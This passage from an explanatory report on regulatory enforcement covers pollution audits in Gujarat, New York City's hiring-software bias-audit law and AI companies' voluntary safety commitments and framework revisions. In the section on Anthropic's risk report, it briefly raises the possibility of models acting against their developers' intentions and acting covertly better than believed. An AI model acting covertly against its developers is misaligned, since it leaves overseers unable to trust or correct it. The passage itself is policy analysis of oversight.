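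Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at US$1,300 per plant and the benefit of the lower pollution at US$7,300, based on strong assumptions about pollution's harm. The Board later issued new guidelines based on the findings, according to IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*. Companies in other industries still commonly choose and pay their own auditors, a conflict of interest that proposals for independent audits of AI systems also have to address.

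### Telling judgement from favouritism

A regulator uses discretion both when it pursues the worst polluters first and when it spares plants owned by a minister's friends. Only sparing the friends is selective enforcement, which is how the IMF treated allies of its powerful members. A regulator that pursues the worst polluters first treats plants differently because their violations differ. It can still leave many violations unpunished, but any plant can escape its attention by polluting less.

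An outsider can't easily tell from penalty totals whether a regulator is sparing a minister's friends. Suppose 40 plants commit equally grave violations and the minister's friends own eight of them. One regulator punishes three-quarters of each group, or six of the friends' plants and 24 of the others. Another punishes none of the friends' plants and 30 of the others. Both can truthfully report 30 penalties for grave violations. To tell the regulators apart, the outsider needs to know how grave each violation was, who committed it and what the regulator did about it.

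An outsider cannot get all of this from the regulator's own files, because the easiest way for a regulator to protect a friend is never to inspect. That sets p to zero for the friend and leaves no recorded violation to ask about. The outsider therefore needs measurements that the regulator did not choose to take.

Duflo and colleagues had such measurements because they did not share their own final pollution readings with the Board. Comparison plants at least five times over the limit in these readings received about 0.67 more inspections in the following year than similar plants within the limit. The average was 1.4 inspections. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for the Board's own past readings, so inspectors must have had other clues, perhaps complaints from neighbours or visible smoke.

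This is fairly good evidence that inspectors went where the pollution was. It does not rule out favouritism, since a regulator can visit dirty plants more often and still avoid a few with powerful owners. An outsider could check for this by comparing equally dirty plants to see whether ownership, political connections or donations predict which ones are visited or penalised. Stone and Kilby made similar comparisons between borrowing governments.

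The Board left plants alone after about 85 percent of inspection readings within the limit, and still did so after about 70 percent of readings more than five times over it. Some of the plants with very high readings had just installed equipment and deserved a chance to show that it worked. Others may have been lucky or well connected. If the Board had to record a reason each time it dropped a serious case, outsiders could check whether it accepted the same excuse from everyone.

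Random inspections deterred little pollution, but they can help a regulator check its inspectors' work. The regulator could let inspectors choose most of their visits and assign the rest by lottery. The lottery visits would show how many violations the inspectors were missing and whether those violations clustered among particular owners. A second team could recheck some of the inspectors' readings, as the engineering colleges did for the auditors. It would also help to publish the targeting criteria in advance, although revealing too much would let plants know when they can safely pollute.

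Even a regulator that honestly targets the most serious violations can weaken the legal limit. If plants know that it rarely punishes anyone less than 1.5 times over the limit, they effectively face a higher one. This targeting may be a sensible use of a small budget, but it makes the written standard misleading to people who live downstream.

### Harrington's puzzle

In 1988 the American economist Winston Harrington drew attention to a puzzle that seems to contradict the compliance condition. As *Regulatory dealing* summarises it, firms complied much of the time even though the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it found and its penalties were small compared with the cost of obeying.

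Harrington's explanation was that regulators take a firm's past record into account. Telle points out in *The threat of regulatory environmental inspection* that in the simplest version of Becker's theory, a firm that gets caught just pays the penalty and carries on. But a regulator can inspect known offenders more often and leave firms with a good record mostly alone, which gives firms a reason to obey beyond the fine itself.

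Suppose that obeying a rule costs a firm 10 a month. A firm on the regulator's ordinary list has a one-in-five chance of inspection each month. If an inspection finds a violation, the firm isn't fined but moves to a watch list. On the watch list, the chance of inspection is one in two, the fine for a violation is 12, and a firm that passes an inspection returns to the ordinary list. A firm that always breaks the rule ends up on the watch list permanently and pays an average of 6 a month in fines. Since this is less than the 10 a month it costs to obey, a calculation for a single month predicts that the firm will never obey.

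The firm can lower its costs by breaking the rule while on the ordinary list and obeying it while on the watch list. It then spends an average of five months on the ordinary list for every two on the watch list, so its costs are 20 every seven months, or about 2.9 a month. It obeys two-sevenths of the time but never pays a fine, so someone who looked only at the fines would conclude that the rule was not being enforced.

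Other economists have proposed different mechanisms. In *Regulatory dealing*, the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. For example, it might overlook a small breach at one of a company's plants if the company cleans up another. Livernois and McKenna (1996) show in *Truth or Consequences?* that lower fines produce more compliance under some conditions. Many firms must report their own emissions, and a high fine gives violators a reason to lie. If the fine is low, more of them may admit the violation, and the regulator can then order them to fix it.

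In all three explanations, leniency serves a purpose, so an unpunished violation is not necessarily a failure. But a regulator could easily use the same reasoning to defend favouritism. Excusing one plant in return for improvements at another is defensible only if the improvements happen, and outsiders can't check that if the deal is secret.

The puzzle may also never have been as large as it seemed. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) examined enforcement records from Norway, which at first seemed to show the same pattern. Inspectors visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they found, yet serious violations were fairly rare. Separating violations by gravity explained most of the puzzle. The authorities were lax about minor violations, which were common, but credibly threatened harsh punishment for serious ones, which were less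 common. The compliance condition predicts this result, which resembles how the Board in Gujarat used its penalties.

In *A dissolving paradox*, an earlier version of their paper, Nyborg and Telle accept that their finding may apply only to Norway. But they argue that nobody had documented the puzzle well in other countries either.

American evidence also suggests that fines can greatly improve compliance even when they are rare. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because the fine raised their estimate of e. An additional fine reduced violations much more than an additional inspection did, and non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

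Some American mills pollute less than the law allows. Shimshack and Ward reported in later work that about 98 percent of plants met the limit on suspended solids in waste water, and an earlier study had found that paper mills discharged only about half the amount allowed of another pollutant. Part of the reason is that discharges vary from day to day, so a mill that wants to avoid an accidental violation has to aim well below the limit. Enforcement made mills leave a wider margin, which reduced pollution even at plants that already complied.

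## New York City's law on hiring software

New York City can't easily tell which employers its law on hiring software covers, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The pollution regulator in Gujarat at least knew which factories it was supposed to oversee.

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants, and critics feared that these tools discriminated by race and sex. The City Council responded by passing Local Law 144 in November 2021, the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, after two rounds of draft rules.

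New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The same duties apply to promotions and to employment agencies.

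A bias audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get its "impact ratio". In the city's own example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 percent), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

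Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The law relies on publicity. Applicants who know a tool is biased can avoid it, and employers who have to publish the figures may choose fairer tools. The rules bar auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor, but the employer or vendor still picks and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat.

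### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this happens when an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Earlier drafts covered most hiring tools, according to SHRM, an association for human resources staff, but the city narrowed the scope late in the process.

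Suppose two employers buy the same program to score applicants, and each combines the score with work experience and a recruiter's opinion. The first employer gives the score 40 percent of the weight and the others 30 percent each, so that employer needs a bias audit. The second gives the score 33 percent, experience 33 percent and the recruiter's opinion 34 percent. As long as it never uses the score to overrule the other two, it has no duties under the law. Applicants to either company see only an online form, so they can't tell how the score is weighted.

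### Small fines and few complaints

The fine is up to US$500 for a first violation and between US$500 and US$1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using one unaudited tool for a year could cost an employer up to US$546,500. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, which could raise the total for an employer with many applicants.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, which allows the city's lawyers to take violators to court but does not require them to. In practice, the department waited for complaints. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous city administration had given it no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera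 Mayuga*). She said the department had received few complaints and would continue its "education-first approach".

In its guidance, the department asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool. Applicants normally learn this from the employer's notice, so an employer that uses a tool without giving notice also withholds the information they need to file a complaint.

### A search of 391 employers

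In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the required documents a few months after enforcement began. They started with employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, then added popular internship providers and companies already known to have published audits. After removing businesses with no likely connection to New York, they drew a random sample of 391. In October and November 2023, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on two job sites.

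| Employers | Number | Published a bias audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students often failed to find anything after clicking through 17 or more pages, and many of the documents they saved were privacy notices or diversity statements. One employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

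The study does not show that 95 percent of these employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring software, or may have used it in a way that the definition does not cover. Some may have emailed their notices to applicants, as the law permits. The students could not see those notices because they did not apply for jobs. Others may not have known about the law, may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have completed an audit and decided to hide it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

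They also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right, but nobody outside the companies could check.

The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people who conduct such audits said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One New York employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but they point out a strong motive. A rejected applicant or a federal agency could use a published ratio of 0.7 as evidence in a discrimination case, so a company's lawyers may reasonably consider a city fine the smaller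 risk.

The sample leans towards employers that hire graduates for professional jobs, and the search took place when the law was new. Compliance may differ among employers such as restaurants and warehouses, and it may have improved since.

### What state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints about hiring software in that period, according to the vendor blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

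The auditors tested the complaint system with 12 calls to 311, the city's information line. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

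The department had also reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how the companies posted the results. In its reviews, the department did not use its enforcement workbook or ask the city's technology office for help, although both were available.

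Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers that had published a bias audit, and all 32 companies came from those lists. The department therefore checked only companies that had at least tried to comply, so publishing an audit increased a company's risk of being caught in a mistake.

In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training, better tracking of complaints and closer study of bias audits. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors identified.

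The first refusal makes the department's claim about non-compliance hard to accept. Two complaints in two years could mean that almost all employers obey the law, or that almost no applicants can tell when an employer breaks it. The department had little evidence about which was true, and it declined to look for more.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to search for violations on its own, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the department may do so but rarely tried. The auditors' reading seems more plausible, since the law's enforcement clause does not mention complaints and the department had already reviewed 32 companies without waiting for a complaint.

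### How the law became optional

The problems reinforce one another. Applicants cannot tell that the software is being used, so they do not complain, and without complaints the department does not investigate. An employer that is unsure whether the law covers its tool then has little reason to decide that it does. If it decides that the tool is not covered, it gives no notice, and later applicants do not know about the software either.

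The threat of a fine was weak, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an employer that has skipped its audit faces a 1 in 100 chance each year that an applicant complains. If complaints get through at the same rate as the auditors' test calls, one in four reaches the department. If the department then recognises violations at the rate it did among the 32 companies, it notices about one in 17. The employer's chance of a penalty each year is therefore about 1 in 6,800, so even the US$547,500 fine has an expected cost of only about US$80 a year.

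The 1 in 100 is a guess, and a missing audit should be easier to recognise than a flawed one. But even if the department acted on every complaint it received, the expected sanction would be only about US$1,400. Suppose that an audit, together with the legal risk of publishing it, costs the employer US$20,000. Then g in the compliance condition is 20,000, and an employer with no other reason to obey will not pay for an audit. A yearly chance of about 4 percent of paying the full fine would be enough to make it comply. The low probability of having to pay the fine is therefore a bigger problem than the size of the fine.

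Relying on complaints costs little and works reasonably well when victims know they have been wronged, as a courier does when a delivery company underpays. It works poorly for hiring software because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. They also have little to gain by complaining, since the law provides for a fine but no compensation for them.

Wright and colleagues would remove most of the employer's discretion. They propose that the law cover any software that scores or ranks job seekers, so an employer could no longer avoid it by adjusting how much weight it says it gives the result. They also suggest that employers file their audits in a standard format in one public repository, where anyone could see whose audit was missing. The wider definition would also require audits of tools that hardly affect who gets hired. That is a real burden, though probably a modest one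 for employers that share a vendor and can pool their data.

Some employers did change their behaviour without the threat of punishment. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that several stopped using the tools, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The 18 employers that published audits took some legal risk by doing so. These employers may have cared about the law or their reputations, or overestimated the chance of a fine.

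### A stricter department in 2026

In January 2026 the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, put Sam Levine in charge of the department. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer regulator. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, says the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, The Chief's report on an October City Council hearing, says Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

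The department has become tougher in other areas. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), published in April, describes a settlement of more than US$5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment of over US$2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees. None of the cases it describes involved Local Law 144. When Cunningham and Witt (2026) reviewed employment rules on AI in August, the New York City news they included was still the Comptroller's audit. The Council has meanwhile passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026), which orders a study of how automated tools affect employees.

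The department refused to search for violations before Levine took over, and Levine may reverse that decision. If Levine doesn't, tougher penalties will achieve little, because the department is now willing to punish employers but seldom learns which ones have broken the law. The World Bank had the opposite problem in the 1980s, when it often paid borrowers that it knew had missed their conditions.

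The department has avoided this problem with food delivery platforms, which must send it monthly reports so that it can spot underpayment quickly. Local Law 144 does not require employers to send the department anything.

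## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

New York's hiring law at least provides for a fine. When the companies building the most capable AI models began making public safety promises in 2023, no outside body was responsible for penalising a company that broke one. The expected sanction is then zero, so a company keeps a promise only if g is less than n.

Much of a company's n is concern for its reputation, which a breach damages only if outsiders notice. Suppose that breaking a promise would save a company 20, that its managers' scruples are worth 5, and that exposure would cost it 60 in lost customers and staff. If outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing, n is 5 + 30 = 35, which is more than the 20 saved, so the company keeps the promise. If the chance is only 10%, n is 5 + 6 = 11, and the company breaks the promise.

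### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to search their models for dangers before release, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run a model. Finally, they agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated images and sound, and publish reports on what each model can and cannot do.

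The companies said they would keep these promises until laws covering the same issues took effect. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the July version covered only models more powerful than any already released. A company behind the leaders could therefore release a new model that none of the promises covered. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best.

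At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. A safety framework is a document in which a developer says how it will assess and limit the dangers of its models. Each company would set its own risk thresholds in its framework, and it promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

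Csernatoni (2024) objected in *The AI Governance Arms Race* that companies can pick and choose among guidelines that nobody enforces. The criticism is fair for the promise to hold back a dangerous model, since outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had crossed its own threshold. The promise to publish a framework was much easier to monitor because anyone could look for the document.

### Scoring the White House promises

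Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' own wording, and scored all sixteen companies on each. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed 76 percent of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements. The team counted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), while Apple came last with 13. Scores also varied widely between promises.

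| What the companies promised to do | Companies with public evidence of doing it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Red-team for all the kinds of risk named in the promise | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
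| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Among the eight promises, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws had the second-lowest average, at 34 percent.

The compliance condition explains some of this pattern. Describing what a model can do also advertises it, so g is negative and a company has reason to keep that promise even without outside pressure. Protecting weights against spies and disloyal staff is expensive, so g is high, and customers can't see whether a company does it, so neglecting it poses little risk to the company's reputation.

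But a score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Just one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some signers mostly use other companies' models and have few model weights of their own to protect. Outsiders have the same trouble judging New York employers that publish no bias audit. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

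Even a high score does not show that a promise changed a company's behaviour. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's existing practices fitted the promises better. This is Schauer's distinction between obeying a rule and acting consistently with it. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they have done to fulfil it. They also recommend more precise wording, because parts of the 2023 text were so vague that they questioned whether such broad promises mean much.

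The White House obtained a new set of promises in September 2026, after a series of AI safety failures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed an accord that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. It is one page long, two pages shorter than the 2023 document that Wang and colleagues found too vague.

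### How a company binds itself

A safety framework is more specific than a promise to a president. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

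A voluntary safety policy can work much like an ordinary rule inside the company that adopts it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of approving decisions to develop or release models. Employees can report violations anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly summary of these reports. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company has followed its main procedures. These measures make violations more likely to be caught.

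The people who enforce Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy can also change it, which weakens it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so it can change a rule without advance notice.

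A company can avoid violating a rule by rewriting it before acting against it. The EU's governments did something similar in 2005, when they loosened the deficit rules that France and Germany had failed to meet. Anthropic's revisions can still draw criticism, because it publishes a log of them. But leaving a policy unchanged also has drawbacks. AI models were mostly chatbots in 2023, and a policy written for them may be a poor fit for the systems that now run code and carry out long tasks on their own.

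### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between full evaluations instead of three; general requirements replaced some specific tests and safety margins | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests, and the science could not support exact margins |
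| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define tests for the next level of danger in advance | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard must stop | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by outsiders was the likelier danger |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry | One company cannot meet the highest standards alone |
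| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | – |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research; full risk reports now go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | The threshold had been hard to define, and some information is too sensitive to share widely |

Not every revision loosened the policy; version 3.2 gave the Trust more power. Version 2.0, however, relaxed two rules that Anthropic had failed to meet. In its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had not designed some tests to establish the safety margin that the first version required. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The admission still suggests that the company took the policy seriously, because outsiders would probably never have learned of a three-day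 delay.

Version 3.0 changed the most, and Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in the post announcing it. The policy's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time they ended. The federal government had shown more interest in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need later were more than any single company could put in place. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

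Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, broadly accepts that reasoning in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

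The timing supports the claim that unenforced rules fail when they become burdensome. Anthropic kept its rules while the level of danger required only safeguards that were, by its own account, manageable, and rewrote them before reaching levels where the safeguards might not be. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds, because Anthropic now says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standards on its own. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text let each company set its own thresholds.

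Version 3.0 replaced some of the old rules with a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. The company has met at least one of them early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it planned to build an internal system by January 2027 that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, and it finished in October 2026. A company can choose goals it expects to reach, though Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in this one.

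### An outside review and a delayed model

The best evidence that promises affect behaviour concerns Anthropic, and much of it is the company's own account. Anthropic says its 2023 policy led it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen conversations for help with making weapons. The company put the full set of safeguards into operation in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's policy.

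Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says responsible practices can spread between companies through hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he asks new recruits who joined because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for scarce researchers puts careless companies at a disadvantage even when regulators do not penalise them. However, he has an obvious interest in believing this, and the effect would weaken if recruits came to care more about pay or about working on the most powerful models.

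Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports, which give outsiders something to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It also lists weaknesses in that argument, such as the possibility that the models are better at acting covertly than the company believes.

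METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report and said in November 2026 that the report understated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. In a separate assessment that month, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A few days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

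The policy now requires Anthropic to obtain an outside review of any risk report that covers a model past that threshold and leaves out important information. METR publicly contradicted the company's account of itself, which is rare in this field, though the order of events doesn't prove that its criticism changed the company's mind. Outsiders still had limited power. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Under the policy, reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their concerns, but the company still selects them, subject to the Trust's approval.

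On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

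Anthropic must have given something up to take these steps, which no regulator had ordered. Amodei presents them as voluntary first steps towards laws he would like to see, so they are better evidence of the company's intentions than of the force of its written policy. A company can also reverse a voluntary decision to delay a model.

The training delay may have only a tiny effect on the world. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in its December 2026 response to Amodei's essay that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. A six-week delay in training can have such a small effect because other developers carry on and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. The estimate depends on many uncertain assumptions, and it doesn't cover whether the extra weeks of safety work will make Anthropic's own model less dangerous.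 But one company's restraint does little to slow the whole industry unless others follow.

### If a rival goes ahead

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks both let the company relax its own requirements in some circumstances. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025, saying it wanted a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The revision removed persuasion from the severe risks the framework tracks and left it to the company's other policies. It also said OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. California law has since given such frameworks some legal force.

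Anthropic's clauses instead list the cases in which it promises to wait. Version 3.4 commits it to two kinds of delay. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay, if necessary, until its own safeguards are at least as good. If a competitor is close behind and careless, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. That may well be the most likely case, and it is the one in which Anthropic would lose the most by waiting.

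The reasoning behind such clauses is sound for each company taken separately. Suppose that delaying a model to add safeguards costs a company 20 if its main rival also waits and 60 if the rival goes ahead, and that its other reasons to wait are worth 40 (n). If q is the chance that the rival waits, the expected gain from breaking the promise is

g = 20q + 60(1 − q) = 60 − 40q.

This is less than 40 only when q is above 0.5. Two identical companies may therefore both wait or both go ahead, depending on what each expects of the other. At q = 0.6, g is 36 and both wait. If an ambiguous announcement lowers each company's estimate to 0.4, g rises to 44 and both go ahead, although neither has become less concerned about safety.

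An escape clause can push q in either direction. A rival that reads OpenAI's clause learns that OpenAI may lower its standards if someone else does so first, which gives the rival a reason to maintain its own. The rival also learns that OpenAI could lower its standards because of a mistaken belief about the rival's safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. Ostrom's players had similar doubts about one another, and they largely overcame them by talking before each round and agreeing on what to do.

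### Why companies cannot easily police one another

AI companies take a legal risk if they agree with one another to hold back their products. Competition law generally forbids such agreements between rivals, since customers then pay more or wait longer. On September 18, 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

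The subscribers may lose, because executives who publicly express similar opinions have not necessarily agreed to anything, and courts usually want evidence of an agreement. But a signed pact to delay new models, with penalties for any company that broke it, would supply much of that evidence. Companies could therefore be punished for enforcing safety promises on each other, while a company that quietly breaks its own promise may face no penalty.

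Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about much of that work, because a company can test its models, improve its security and publish its methods without consulting anyone. The waiver matters more for promises to slow down, because keeping one puts a company at a disadvantage unless its rivals slow down too.

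An antitrust exemption that let AI companies discuss how fast to release products could also let them use safety as cover for protecting their profits, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it clear, for example, that companies may share information about dangerous incidents, but it would probably help less with an agreement to delay releases.

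Legislation would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies that obey the same law need no agreement with one another. Amodei is asking the government to supply the penalties that his company's own policy lacks. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and would limit the pace of development.

### The Paris Call

Governments have continued to seek voluntary commitments. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

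In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that such promises can do harm. He compares them to money printed by a central bank, because each new declaration without enforcement makes all of them worth less. He adds that the public may demand fewer real laws because it believes it is already protected. He offers no measurements of these effects, and says his argument would fail if successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely.

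There is some evidence that voluntary commitments can lead to binding rules. Anthropic says that voluntary frameworks, including its own, helped shape early AI policy, and that California, New York and the EU, through its code of practice, have begun to require such documents. Floridi accepts that non-binding rules can lead to binding ones, as decades of non-binding principles did for European data protection law. He objects to declarations that replace binding rules.

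To tell the two apart in advance, he looks for a review date, a timetable for binding rules, duties for named parties, and some monitoring or reporting. The Paris Call's promise to share alerts is a modest form of reporting. But the Call has no timetable, and the words "where appropriate" let each company decide when to accept outside testing. It also gives OpenAI and Anthropic little assurance about Google and Meta, which compete with them and have not made even these promises.

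## California's frontier AI law and the case against OpenAI

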